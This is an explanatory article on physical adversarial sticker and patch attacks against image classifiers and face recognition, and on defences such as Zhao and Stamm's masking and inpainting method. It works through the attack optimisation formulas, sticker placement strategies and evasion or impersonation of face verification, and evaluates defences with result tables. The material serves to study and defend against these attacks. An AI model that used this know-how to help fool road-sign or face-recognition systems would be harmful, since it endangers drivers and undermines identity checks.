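# Defences against multi-sticker physical attacks on image classifiers, and whether they carry over to face recognition

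## Sticker attacks, image classifiers and face matching

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 45". Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that deliberately altering an image can make such a network give a wrong answer. The early attacks changed every pixel by a tiny amount, which requires access to the digital image. A physical attack instead changes the object in front of the camera. The attacker prints a pattern and sticks it on the object.

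A patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels the attacker controls completely, and a sticker is a printed patch. A multi-sticker attack places two or more separate stickers on the same object. Defences are meant to keep the classifier's output correct despite the stickers, and researchers designed most of them for a single patch. Face recognition systems are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, through patterns printed on glasses, hats or stickers, but instead of classifying a single image, they often determine whether two images show the same person.

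### How a classifier reaches its answer

The network passes the pixel values through layers of arithmetic whose constants come from training. The last layer produces one number per class. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to one, and the system reports the class with the largest score. LISA-CNN, a small road-sign network used in much of the sticker research, has three layers that detect local patterns and one that combines them into a score for each of 17 common US signs.

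An attacker only needs another class to score higher than the correct one, whose score may stay fairly high. Any wrong class will do in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. An attacker who has the network's parameters (the white-box case) can calculate how each score responds to a small change in each pixel and use this to improve a pattern step by step. Without the parameters (the black-box case), the attacker has to query the system, or develop the pattern on a substitute network and hope that it works on the real one.

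### A patch that works on any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) studied attacks that don't try to hide the change. *Adversarial Patch* describes a printable image that makes a classifier output "toaster" almost regardless of what else is in view.

The procedure starts from an arbitrary patch p. The computer draws a random photograph x, a random location l and a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the transformed patch into the photograph. Call the result A(p, x, l, t). The classifier then gives a probability for the target class c, the computer adjusts p so as to raise that probability, and the cycle repeats with new random draws. In one line:

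choose p to maximise E[ log Pr(c | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where E is the average over photographs, locations and transformations. Because the average runs over many photographs, the patch cannot depend on any one background, and an attacker can make it without knowing the scene in advance.

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, using 400 random images for each patch size. The patches did far better than a pasted picture of a real toaster. In a test with a printed patch, a network classified a tabletop scene as "banana" with 97% confidence, then as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was on the table. This test covered only one scene, so it doesn't give a success rate. The printed patch also worked on a phone application whose network they had not used, but only when it filled a large part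 of the picture.

Their explanation is that a training photograph may contain several objects but has only one label, so the network learns to find the most salient item. The patch competes with the banana, without disguising it, by being more salient to the network than any real object. That salience gives a defence something to look for.

### Why attackers optimise over angle, distance and light

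A pattern tuned to one exact image tends to stop working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with Expectation Over Transformation, a method that optimises the pattern to raise the average probability of the target class over a range of simulated viewing conditions. Brown and colleagues used a variant of it. The simulated conditions typically include rotation, changes of size to represent distance, and changes of brightness to represent lighting. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists common settings, including rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and scaling from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original size.

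The results were strong for flat images and more mixed for solid objects. Across 1,000 flat images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations, the network's output was the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time on average. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 of the photographs and as a turtle in two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was classified that way in 59 of 100 photographs.

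The wider the range of conditions an attack has to work in, the larger the change it generally needs. A sticker that works from many angles is therefore likely to be a strong and visible signal, and a defender cannot count on blur, distance or poor light to neutralise it.

### Black and white stickers on road signs

The multi-sticker attack central to the defence literature comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted to change how a classifier labelled one particular object, a stop sign, using black and white stickers that a passer-by would take for graffiti.

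The placement of the stickers is part of the attack. In a first pass the optimiser may alter the whole surface of the sign, under a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and the changes gather where the classifier is most vulnerable. The attacker then lays a mask M over those areas (ones where a sticker goes, zeros elsewhere) and computes the final change δ inside it:

choose δ to minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), c ) ]

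The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS, the non-printability score, grows when the pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, f is the classifier and J is a loss that is large when the classifier's answer is far from the target class c. The average is over many images xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from various distances and angles in varied light, and others are synthetic variants with altered cropping and brightness. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each image.

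Eykholt and colleagues photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. LISA-CNN classified the sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video taken in a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. A similar set of stickers succeeded against a second network, trained mostly on German signs, from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

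In the 15 photographs, "speed limit 45" was the top prediction, with scores between 0.37 and 0.79, but "stop" came second in 13 of them, so the stickers had not removed all evidence of a stop sign. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, who had full access to two fairly small networks and cropped every image by hand to match those used in the optimisation. With looser, partly random cropping, the targeted success rate against LISA-CNN fell to 70%, but the network still gave a wrong answer of some kind 90% of the time, which is the more important figure for a defender.

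Later work suggests that the stickers need not be specific to one sign. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes attacks using one or two plain black or white stickers meant to work across different street signs.

### The attacked image in one formula

Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, put both attacks into the same notation. Let S be the unaltered scene, M the mask and P the colours of the stickers. The attacked image is then

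(1 − M)S + MP

with the calculation done separately at each pixel. Where M is 0 the pixel keeps its value from the scene, and where M is 1 the sticker replaces it. A single patch gives a mask with one connected block of ones. Several stickers give a mask with several separate blocks, and the share of ones in the whole mask is the part of the image that the attacker has used. For the patch of Brown and colleagues P may take any colour, whereas for the road-sign stickers it is black or white.

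The defender receives only the finished image and normally doesn't know M, P or the number of blocks, so a defence has to guess them, bound them or work without them. The formula also leaves out how uneven light, curved surfaces and blur change a sticker's colours and soften its edges in a photograph. For this reason, Zhao and Stamm tested their defence on photographs of 90 altered signs rather than on digital simulations.

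Two attacks that fit the same formula can differ in the features a defence uses to detect them. The road-sign stickers have little texture, and Zhao and Stamm argue that the stickers work with the sign's content to redirect the classifier's decision, while the patch of Brown and colleagues draws the network's attention to itself. A method that searches for highly textured regions that draw the network's attention may find the patch and miss the stickers.

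For faces, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) writes the attacked image in the same way, with P standing for a sticker, a hat, a pair of glasses or a pattern of light. Face recognition networks differ from image classifiers in what they do with the image afterwards.

### How a face model compares two images

A typical face recognition system photographs the person, aligns and normalises the face, and passes it to a network. In many systems, the network outputs an embedding, a vector that describes the face numerically, rather than choosing from a list of names.

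*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), an influential early system, trained a network to turn each face image into a vector of 128 numbers with length one. Each training example combined two images of one person with one image of somebody else. Training penalised the network unless the squared distance between the two matching images' vectors was smaller, by a set margin, than the squared distance from one of them to the stranger's vector. The network thus learned a measure of similarity that also works for people who were not in the training data.

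To check an identity, the system compares the new image with an enrolled image, the trusted reference picture of the person. It accepts the match if the distance between the two images' embeddings is below a threshold.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers instead of 128. The enrolled image of Anna gives (1, 0) and a new photograph of her gives (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.40. With a threshold of 1.1, the value Schroff and colleagues use in an illustration, the system accepts her. Now Anna puts on stickers that move her embedding to (0.28, 0.96). The squared distance rises to 0.52 + 0.92 = 1.44 and the system rejects her, although the stickers have not made her look like anyone else in particular.

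Many papers use cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two vectors and is higher for more similar faces. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity and distance give the same information, since the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. In the example, Anna's cosine similarity to her enrolled image falls from 0.8 to 0.28.

There is no universal threshold. Developers usually set it using labelled pairs of images, for instance at the point where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally frequent. In *How Far is Too Far?*, Viotto, Samonek and colleagues (2026) used this method to obtain an average threshold of 1.20 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of face photographs. Their own label-free method gave 1.28. These are unsquared distances (about 1.44 and 1.64 when squared), so they cannot be compared directly with the 1.1 above. Both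 thresholds gave 86% accuracy on ordinary pairs. The choice may matter more under attack, because the threshold determines how far a sticker has to move an embedding.

### Two face tasks and how researchers score them

Closed-set identification means choosing a face's identity from a fixed list of people whom the network saw in training. It is an ordinary classification task, like recognising road signs, except that the classes are people. Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, who may never have appeared in training. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, a patch defence for faces, point out that many patch defences target image classification, whereas real-world face systems often have to deal with unknown people.

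An attacker on a face system aims for either evasion or impersonation. Evasion, which some papers call dodging, means not being matched to oneself, as in Anna's case. Impersonation means being matched to someone else. In closed-set identification, evasion corresponds to an untargeted attack on a classifier and impersonation to a targeted one. In verification, the evading attacker lowers the cosine similarity between the attacked image and another image of the same person, while the impersonator raises the similarity to an image of the victim.

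The natural measure for closed-set identification is accuracy, the share of images that receive the right name. Verification needs two rates, because a system could accept every genuine user simply by accepting everyone. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor pairs (images of two different people) that the system accepts. The true accept rate (TAR), which Schroff and colleagues call the validation rate, is the share of genuine pairs (two images of the same person) that it accepts. Both rise as the distance threshold becomes more lenient, so researchers fix one and report the other. Liu and colleagues report TAR at a FAR of 0.001. With 10,000 impostor pairs, this means setting the threshold so that 10 of them pass, then counting the genuine pairs that pass at that threshold. If 9,500 of 10,000 genuine pairs pass, the TAR is 95%.

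A TAR of 95% and an accuracy of 95% therefore measure different things. TAR on attacked genuine pairs measures only evasion. To measure impersonation, an experimenter has to count the attacked impostor pairs that the system accepts.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

These figures all depend on what the attacker knew. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses that knowledge and is restricted only by the threat model. If a defence removes suspicious regions and then classifies the rest of the image, an ordinary attack optimises the stickers only to fool the classifier, while an adaptive attack also optimises them to avoid removal.

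Testing a defence with ready-made attacks is not enough, even if they are the strongest available. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences, so there is a good chance that they will work poorly on a new one whether or not it is sound. For example, the new defence may merely distort the gradients that the attack relies on. High accuracy against an attacker who is unaware of the defence is therefore weak evidence of security, for both road signs and faces.

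## What placement and number of stickers mean for a defence

An attacker who knows the defence can adapt the layout of the stickers as well as the pattern on them. Four properties describe a layout: the number of stickers, their total area, the distance between them, and who chooses their positions. The total area, called the patch budget, is the share of image pixels that the attacker may change. Experimenters often vary several of these properties at once and report the result as the effect of "multiple patches", although each property causes a different problem for a defence.

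### Four stickers on one sign

On a square road sign that fills 200 by 200 pixels of an image, a single sticker of 40 by 40 pixels covers 1,600 of the sign's 40,000 pixels, or 4%. The attacker can cut it into four stickers of 20 by 20 pixels without changing the total area covered. If the attacker puts the four pieces together to form the original square, a defence faces much the same task as before.

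If each piece is moved towards a different corner of the sign, 20 pixels in from the edges, the smallest rectangle that contains all four measures 160 by 160 pixels. That is 64% of the sign, and 94% of the rectangle is unaltered sign. A defence that blacks out one rectangle around everything suspicious would have removed the single sticker by covering 4% of the sign. With the four separated stickers, it leaves the classifier only a border 20 pixels wide.

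Two stickers in opposite corners would produce the same rectangle, so its size depends on the distance between stickers and very little on their number. A defence that covers each sticker separately avoids the large rectangle, but number then matters because the defence has to find every sticker, and missing one may be enough for the attack to succeed.

Distance also matters inside the network, because each local feature that a convolutional network computes depends on a limited window of the image, called its receptive field. The network can be thought of as making a local prediction from each window and then averaging them. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured what a small patch does to these local predictions in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier whose windows are 483 pixels wide, wider than the images it normally receives. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet,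 a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%, and the network's final answer was wrong for 99.1% of the images.

Their remedy starts with a network that uses small windows, for example 17 by 17 pixels, so that a patch can affect only some of them. Such a window has 184 × 184 = 33,856 possible positions on the imaginary sign. The single sticker overlaps 3,136 of these (9%) if it lies well inside the sign, while the four separated stickers, with the same total area, overlap 5,184 (15%).

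### From a few stickers to arbitrary pixels

The attacker can keep dividing the same area into smaller stickers. A hundred stickers of 4 by 4 pixels still cover 4% of the sign. If they are placed in a regular grid, one every 20 pixels, the gaps between them are 16 pixels wide, so every window of 17 by 17 pixels contains part of at least one sticker. A limit on total area alone therefore guarantees little about how much of the network's evidence stays clean.

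At the end of this process, the attacker has 1,600 single pixels to place anywhere. A sparse attack is one that changes a limited number of arbitrary pixels. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024) defines patch attacks as sparse attacks whose pixels must form patches of a given shape and number, and *Sparse-RS* (2020) also treats patches as a type of sparse attack. Patches are easier to defend against than arbitrary pixels because of this restriction, and each additional patch loosens it.

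The number of possible layouts grows just as quickly. The single sticker has 161 × 161 = 25,921 possible positions on the sign, while four small stickers have about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations if they may overlap. This growth also makes the attacker's search harder, since an optimiser cannot follow a gradient from one position to a better one. But a defender who wants a guarantee still has to withstand every layout, because the attacker needs only one that works.

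Printed stickers stay well short of the limit. A sticker that is four pixels wide in the image shrinks to two when the camera is twice as far away, and blur mixes it with the sign around it. An attacker who has to fool a camera in a moving car therefore has good reason to use a few larger stickers. On the road, the realistic number is probably closer to two or ten than to a hundred.

### Who chooses the positions

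*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports that early patch attacks fixed the patch in a corner or at the centre of the object, and that guided placement raised attack success by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions. A defence tested only against patches in one corner may therefore look stronger than it is.

An attacker can search for good positions without knowing the network's parameters. *Sparse-RS* describes a random search over both the location and the content of a patch, guided by the network's responses. The search was limited to 10,000 queries for a 20-by-20-pixel patch that only had to cause an error, and 50,000 for a 40-by-40-pixel patch that had to produce a chosen class. *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) optimises the shape, location, number and content of the patches together, and notes that earlier attacks often simplified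 the problem by treating each factor independently. If so, results from those attacks may understate what several patches can do.

Attackers choose positions for the road-sign stickers using a published procedure, so a defender can run it too and estimate where the stickers are likely to be. One version of Zhao and Stamm's defence relies on this estimate. It would become unreliable if the attacker deliberately picked second-best positions.

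Xiang and colleagues' proof, by contrast, covers every position, including positions on top of the object, so it doesn't matter who chooses the position. But it requires all the altered pixels to lie in one connected region, and the defender needs an upper bound on that region's size. They chose this restriction because a good provable defence against even one patch was still an open problem at the time.

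### One patch against four of the same total area

Isolating the effect of the number of stickers requires holding their total area constant. Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023) did this on Imagenette in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, comparing one patch with four patches that each had a quarter of its area. They trained the patches with LaVAN, which optimises a patch's pixels in the digital image. The attacker had full access to the network and faced no defence.

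With 4% of the image under attack, the two networks behaved very differently:

| Network | Accuracy with one patch | Accuracy with four patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 88.7% | 1.1% |
| VGG16 | 10.5% | 13.2% |

Splitting the patch into four turned a weak attack on ResNet18 into an almost complete success, but made the attack on VGG16 slightly less effective. One patch had already reduced VGG16's accuracy to roughly the level of random guessing among ten classes, so four patches had less room to lower it, though accuracy can fall much further, as it did to 1.1% on ResNet18. The difference of 2.7 percentage points on VGG16 is also small enough that another round of patch training might reverse it.

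The ResNet18 figure for one patch is surprisingly high. Xiang and colleagues used a smaller patch, 3% of the pixels, on images from the same ten classes and made ResNet-50 fail almost every time. Their network and attack procedure were different, so the results do not conflict, but the comparison suggests that a better-made or better-placed single patch might have done far more damage to ResNet18. In that case, part of the gap between one patch and four is due to the weakness of the single patch.

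Sharma and colleagues do not state where they put the four patches or how far apart they were. Their experiment holds total area constant, but it cannot separate the effect of the number of patches from the effects of distance and position. Four patches may succeed because of their number alone, because they reach more of the network's windows, or because four positions give a better chance of hitting a vulnerable spot. The experiment does show that arrangements with the same total area can differ in effectiveness, and that which one is more effective can depend on the network.

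In another of their tests, each patch covered about 5% of the image and lay at a random position. Each added patch therefore covered about another 5%, and any loss of accuracy could come from the larger area alone. Sharma, in *Towards safeguarding convolutional neural networks against physical corruptions* (2023), presents three multi-patch attacks, Split, Mono-Multi and Poly-Multi, and concludes that such attacks overcome existing defences. Only comparisons at equal total area can show whether a defence failed because of the number of patches or because of their area.

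### Flat stickers and the network's attention

The road-sign stickers may differ from a single patch in more than geometry. Zhao and Stamm argue that plain stickers work in combination with the sign, while a textured patch captures the network's attention. This difference matters for defences that first locate the attacked area and then remove or weaken it. Some of these look for strong local changes in pixel values, which a densely patterned patch produces across its whole surface but a plain sticker produces only at its edges. Others look for the part of the image that most influences the network. If Zhao and Stamm are right, that part may not be where the stickers are.

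They illustrate this with Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of an image a network relies on. It takes the maps of local features from a late layer, weights each map by how strongly a class score responds to it, and adds them up to produce a heat map over the image. "Attention" here means only a high value on such a heat map.

Their two examples are a pedestrian-crossing sign and a speed-limit sign, each shown before and after an attack with several stickers. On the crossing sign, the attack shifted the hot area off the sign, so a defence that removed the hot area would have left the stickers in place. On the attacked speed-limit sign, the hot area covered nearly the whole sign, so removing it would have removed the stickers along with almost everything the classifier needed to recognise the sign.

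Two heat maps are enough to refute the idea that the hottest region always marks the stickers, but they cannot show how often it fails to. Measuring how much of the hot area fell on stickers across all 90 signs in Zhao and Stamm's test set would have given much stronger evidence. The two examples also differ in where attention goes, and have in common only that the hot area is a poor guide to where the stickers are.

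The examples also do not show that flatness is the cause. Testing that would require a textured patch on the same signs, against the same network, with the same number of pieces in the same places. The small road-sign network may also produce coarser heat maps than the large classifiers for which researchers developed most attention-based defences.

Zhao and Stamm's argument has some indirect support from their test of two existing patch defences on photographs of attacked signs. Local smoothing, which dampens regions with strong local changes, corrected none of the wrong answers. Digital watermarking, which detects and repairs regions with unusual influence on the network, corrected 22%. Their argument predicts these poor results, but the defences were built for one patch and may have failed because there were several. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of texture from the effect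 of number.

Other attacks show that texture and number can vary independently. The equal-area experiment used four LaVAN patches, all patterned. *PatchAttack* (2020) includes an attack that uses only flat rectangles, either grey or in a chosen colour. A program trained by trial and error places them one after another on ordinary photographs, and its reward includes a penalty for the area they cover. Because the rectangles have no pattern, their effect must come from what they hide, where they lie and what colour they are. This fits the idea that stickers work with the scene, and it means that a defender cannot assume flat stickers are a threat only to road signs.

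### What each family of defences takes for granted

A defence may be limited to a certain number of patches by its design, or only by what it has been tested on. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) reviews recent defences of both kinds. Themis looks for dense areas of strong activity in the network's first layer and checks whether covering one changes the network's answer. Its design allows for at most one patch per image. Jedi, which searches for areas with unusually irregular pixel values, and PAD, which searches for areas that look out of place, could in principle handle several patches on one object, but their developers did not evaluate that case, so their performance there is unknown.

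*Jujutsu* (2021) extends a single-patch defence to several patches by repeating it. The defence finds a suspicious region, repairs it and continues until the remaining suspicious features no longer cause errors when transferred to other images. It gave the right answer for 77.47% of attacked images with one patch, 73.11% with two and 46.98% with three. Detection did not get worse, and the defence still recognised over 96% of attacked images with about 2% false alarms, so the difficulty lay in restoring the correct answer. Each repair replaces part of the picture with a guess, which may explain why accuracy fell much more with the third patch than with the second.

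Another approach is to detect attacks without counting the patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues added one, two or four patches to each of 3,334 ImageNet photographs. They then counted the points in the network whose activity exceeded a threshold, and repeated the count as they raised the threshold. The resulting curve had a different shape for attacked images than for clean ones, however many patches there were. Their detector uses the changes across many thresholds, so it doesn't need the number of patches as an input. It relies on patches producing dense local clusters of activity and discards isolated points as outliers, so these results don't show how well it would detect an attack close to the arbitrary-pixel limit. *Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) extends the idea from detecting an attack to recovering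 the right answer, independently of the number and shape of the patches.

The table compares the main families of defence. "Found by search" means the defence has to locate the patch and fails if it gets the location wrong. "Any position" means the method covers all positions by design, if the other assumptions hold.

| Defence family | Number of patches | Shape | Size | Must the position be known? |
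|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and covering a suspicious region (Themis, *Jujutsu*) | One at a time; *Jujutsu* repeats the step | Compact region | No proved limit; depends on tuned thresholds | No, found by search |
| Mapping all suspicious regions (Jedi, PAD) | Several in principle, untested on one object | Follows the map; Jedi drops sparse areas | No proved limit; depends on thresholds | No, found by search |
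| Comparing activity across thresholds (Byrd Victorica and colleagues) | Any | Dense local clusters | No fixed size | No |
| Total-variation cleaning (Sharma and colleagues) | One or several | Local blocks | Needed to set the block size | No, scans the whole image |
| Limiting and masking local features (Xiang and colleagues) | One | One connected region, mainly a square | Upper bound needed | No, any position |
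| Trying combinations of covering masks (PatchCleanser, ViP) | One, extended to two, in PatchCleanser; two in ViP | Must fit under the masks | Known in advance | No, any position |
| Altering likely sticker areas (Zhao and Stamm) | Several | The attack's own mask, or small square windows | Small relative to the object | Not strictly: known, estimated or guessed at random |

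## The defence built for multi-sticker attacks on road signs

Zhao and Stamm designed their defence to damage the stickers more than the sign, on the intuition that an adversarial pattern is more fragile than the object beneath it. If a program blots out several small regions of the picture, a stop sign may keep enough of its shape and lettering for the network to recognise it, while stickers that have to work together lose their effect. When they presented the method at a workshop of the 2020 European Conference on Computer Vision, they knew of no earlier defence designed for this kind of attack.

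A program chooses which regions of the image to alter, alters them, and passes the result to the classifier, which needs no retraining. Each of these three steps has several versions, and the best combination depends on how much the defender knows.

### Three levels of knowledge

In every case the defender has full access to the classifier and knows its list of classes. A non-blind defender also knows whether a sign carries stickers, and their position and colour. Nobody defending a real camera has this information about the stickers, so the non-blind results mainly show how well the repair works when the defender doesn't have to find them.

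A semi-blind defender knows the attack method and can run it, but doesn't know whether the sign in a given image has stickers or where they are. A blind defender doesn't know the method either.

### Choosing the regions

The non-blind defender simply uses the attack's own mask. The semi-blind defender has to estimate it, by re-running the attack of Eykholt and colleagues.

Suppose the network labels a photograph "speed limit 45". The defender assumes that an attacker used stickers to produce that label. The defender then runs the attack on a stop sign, with "speed limit 45" as the target, and records where the stickers end up. Repeating this for a yield sign, a crossing sign and every other class gives one mask of sticker positions for each class the sign might really belong to. If the photograph shows a stop sign with stickers, the mask made for "stop" should roughly cover them.

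With 17 classes, each target has 16 masks, so the defender has to run the attack 272 times and can do so in advance. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 999,000 runs, and a system that compares photographs of unknown people has no list of classes for which to run the attack.

Applying all the masks is slow and can damage the sign, so Zhao and Stamm also tested smaller sets. In ranked selection, the defender treats the highest-scoring class as the attack's target and uses only the masks for the next k classes in the ranking. They reason that small stickers probably push an image only just across the boundary of its true class, so the true class should still score highly. This fits the results of Eykholt and colleagues, in which "stop" usually remained in second place. The alternative is to pick k masks at random.

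A blind defender cannot estimate anything, so it covers random square windows of the image. It uses many different masks in the hope that several will disrupt the stickers. In the overlapping version, the program draws each window's position independently, so some windows overlap. In the non-overlapping version, it divides the image into a grid and picks a fixed number of cells, which spreads the windows more evenly.

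### Repainting or filling in

Zhao and Stamm tried two ways of altering a region. One, remapping, replaces the pixel values by a fixed rule. One rule turns every pixel white, and another turns every pixel black. A third, threshold remapping, turns bright pixels black and dark pixels white, which reverses the colours of black and white stickers.

Inpainting instead fills the region with content reconstructed from the rest of the image. The goal is to remove the sticker, whereas remapping leaves a visible mark and is meant only to break the pattern.

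The program can apply several masks in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, it applies each mask to the result of the previous one, producing a single image with all the changes. In parallel, it applies each mask to a separate copy of the original image and classifies each copy.

The parallel version then merges the answers by majority voting or softmax fusion. Majority voting picks the class that ranks first for the most copies. Softmax fusion adds up each class's scores over all copies and picks the largest total, so confident answers count for more. Suppose two of three copies score 0.40 for "speed limit 45" and 0.38 for "stop", while the third scores 0.05 and 0.90. Majority voting picks "speed limit 45" by two to one, but softmax fusion picks "stop", with a total of 1.66 against 0.85.

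### Six signs, ninety attacks

The experiments used LISA-CNN, the small road-sign network that Eykholt and colleagues had trained. Zhao and Stamm bought six road signs: crossing, stop, yield, signal ahead, speed limit 25 and speed limit 45. They photographed each sign without stickers from 11 angles, between 50 degrees left and 50 degrees right, and used these 66 images to develop the attacks and to check the network. The network classified all of them correctly, although Eykholt and colleagues had reported 91% accuracy on their own test data.

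They then attacked each sign with 15 other classes as targets, for a total of 90 attacks. For each attack, they computed the stickers digitally, projected the result onto the real sign, and stuck black and white pieces where the projection showed them. They photographed the sign from the front and cropped the picture to about 340 by 340 pixels.

Without a defence, the network misclassified all 90 photographs. In 95.56% of them, or 86, it gave the class that the attacker wanted.

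### How well each version worked

Three measures describe the results. The defence rate is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classifies correctly once the defence is on. The classification drop is the accuracy lost on signs without stickers when the defence is on. Post-defence accuracy combines the two into the share of all images classified correctly. Zhao and Stamm assume that half of all images are under attack, so a system with no defence scores 0.5.

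| Defence | Defence rate | Classification drop | Post-defence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blind, threshold remapping | 0.9222 | 0 | 0.9611 |
| Non-blind, inpainting | 0.6778 | 0 | 0.8389 |
| Semi-blind, inpainting in sequence with three ranked masks | 0.7001 | 0 | 0.8501 |
| Blind, inpainting in parallel with 100 random masks and softmax fusion | 0.4102 | 0.0017 | 0.7043 |
| Digital watermarking | 0.2222 | 0 | 0.6111 |
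| JPEG compression | 0.1333 | 0 | 0.5667 |
| Median filtering | 0.3777 | 0.3333 | 0.5222 |
| Local smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5000 |

When the stickers' positions were known, threshold remapping restored the right answer for 83 of the 90 photographs. Turning everything white or everything black restored fewer than half, as expected, since each rule affects only about half of the stickers. The non-blind classification drop is zero by definition because this defender does not alter clean signs.

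Inpainting did worse than threshold remapping here. Zhao and Stamm attribute this mainly to small misalignments between the digital masks and the stickers on the real sign. Any part of a sticker outside the mask stays in the picture and may also affect what the program fills in.

The order reverses when the defender has to guess the stickers' location, and inpainting does better than threshold remapping. Remapping the wrong region inverts part of a clean sign and can act like a new sticker. It reached a defence rate of 0.6453 when applied in parallel with all six available masks and softmax fusion, but misclassified a sixth of the clean signs. Inpainting the wrong region is usually less harmful because the filling resembles its surroundings.

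Applying the masks in sequence also helped. With all six masks, inpainting had a defence rate of 0.70 in sequence and about 0.35 in parallel. In parallel, each copy has just one region repaired, so the copies in which the stickers survive can outvote the one with the right mask. But six successive repairs caused a sixth of the clean signs to be misclassified. With ranked selection, one mask gave a defence rate of 0.38, two gave 0.63 and three gave 0.70, all with no classification drop. A fourth and fifth mask did not raise the rate further. Three randomly chosen masks reached only 0.535, with a drop of 0.0834.

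These rates come from 90 photographs, so small differences between versions mean little. If the photographs were independent, a rate of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.78. The real uncertainty is greater because the photographs show only six signs. The gap between the semi-blind method and digital watermarking is still much too large to be due to chance.

### Covering most of the image at random

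The blind defence got its best result by masking 62.5% of the image with windows of 8 by 8 pixels. The window counts that Zhao and Stamm report fit only an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which divides into 16 such windows. Each random mask therefore covered 10 of the 16, and inpainting had to rebuild most of the image from the other six.

The layout of the stickers also affects how well the method works. If they touch only one cell, a mask has a 62.5% chance of covering it. If they touch four, the chance of covering all four is (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13), or 11.5%. About 12 of the 100 copies would then be free of stickers, and in the rest the masks would at best weaken the attack. Spreading the same sticker area over more of the sign should therefore make the blind defence less effective, although Zhao and Stamm did not test this.

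Non-overlapping windows worked better than overlapping ones, with defence rates of 0.4102 and 0.2415 for otherwise equivalent methods. Using the 100 masks in sequence made the network misclassify 63% of the clean signs even with non-overlapping windows, presumably because hardly any original content was left. Remapping barely helped a blind defender, and its best post-defence accuracy was 0.5222. For the best method, majority voting and softmax fusion made almost no difference (0.7031 against 0.7043).

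Processing 100 masks took 0.4 seconds on average with unoptimised code. A car at 20 miles per hour travels about 3.6 metres in that time.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Because every attack in the experiment succeeded, the formula for post-defence accuracy (PDA) is simple:

PDA = (1 − π)(A − CD) + π × DR

Here π is the share of images under attack, A is the accuracy on clean signs without the defence, CD is the classification drop and DR is the defence rate. For the blind method, with A = 1 and π = 0.5, this gives

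0.5 × (1 − 0.0017) + 0.5 × 0.4102 = 0.4992 + 0.2051 = 0.7043

Half of all road signs do not carry adversarial stickers. Lowering π in the same formula changes the comparison considerably:

| Share of images under attack | No defence | Blind method | Semi-blind method | Median filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 70.4% | 85.0% | 52.2% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 93.9% | 97.0% | 63.8% |
| 1% | 99.00% | 99.24% | 99.70% | 66.4% |
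| 0.1% | 99.90% | 99.77% | 99.97% | 66.6% |

When one image in a thousand is under attack, the blind method causes more errors than it prevents. It breaks even when π × DR = (1 − π) × CD, where π is the attack rate, which happens when about one image in 240 (0.4%) is attacked. This formula weights every error equally, but missing a stop sign can be far more dangerous than the average error, so a defender may still accept the extra errors.

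The break-even point depends almost entirely on the classification drop, which is the least certain number in the experiment. For every method without a random element, the reported drop is zero, one sixth or one third, which suggests that Zhao and Stamm measured it on one clean photograph of each of the six signs. A drop of 0.0017 is one error in 600 trials, which would fit 100 random repetitions on the same six pictures. If a method makes no errors on six independent photographs, its true error rate could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. With a true drop of 1%, the blind method would break even only if attacks made up 2.4% of all images.

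### Older defences on the same photographs

JPEG compression and median filtering alter the whole image. Strong JPEG compression discards fine detail, and median filtering replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Zhao and Stamm tried several settings of both and reported the best ones. Compression corrected 12 of the 90 photographs. Median filtering corrected 34, more than either of the two older patch defences, but caused errors on a third of the clean signs. Stickers are large enough to survive mild filtering, and strong filtering destroys the sign along with the stickers. Local masks are meant to solve this problem.

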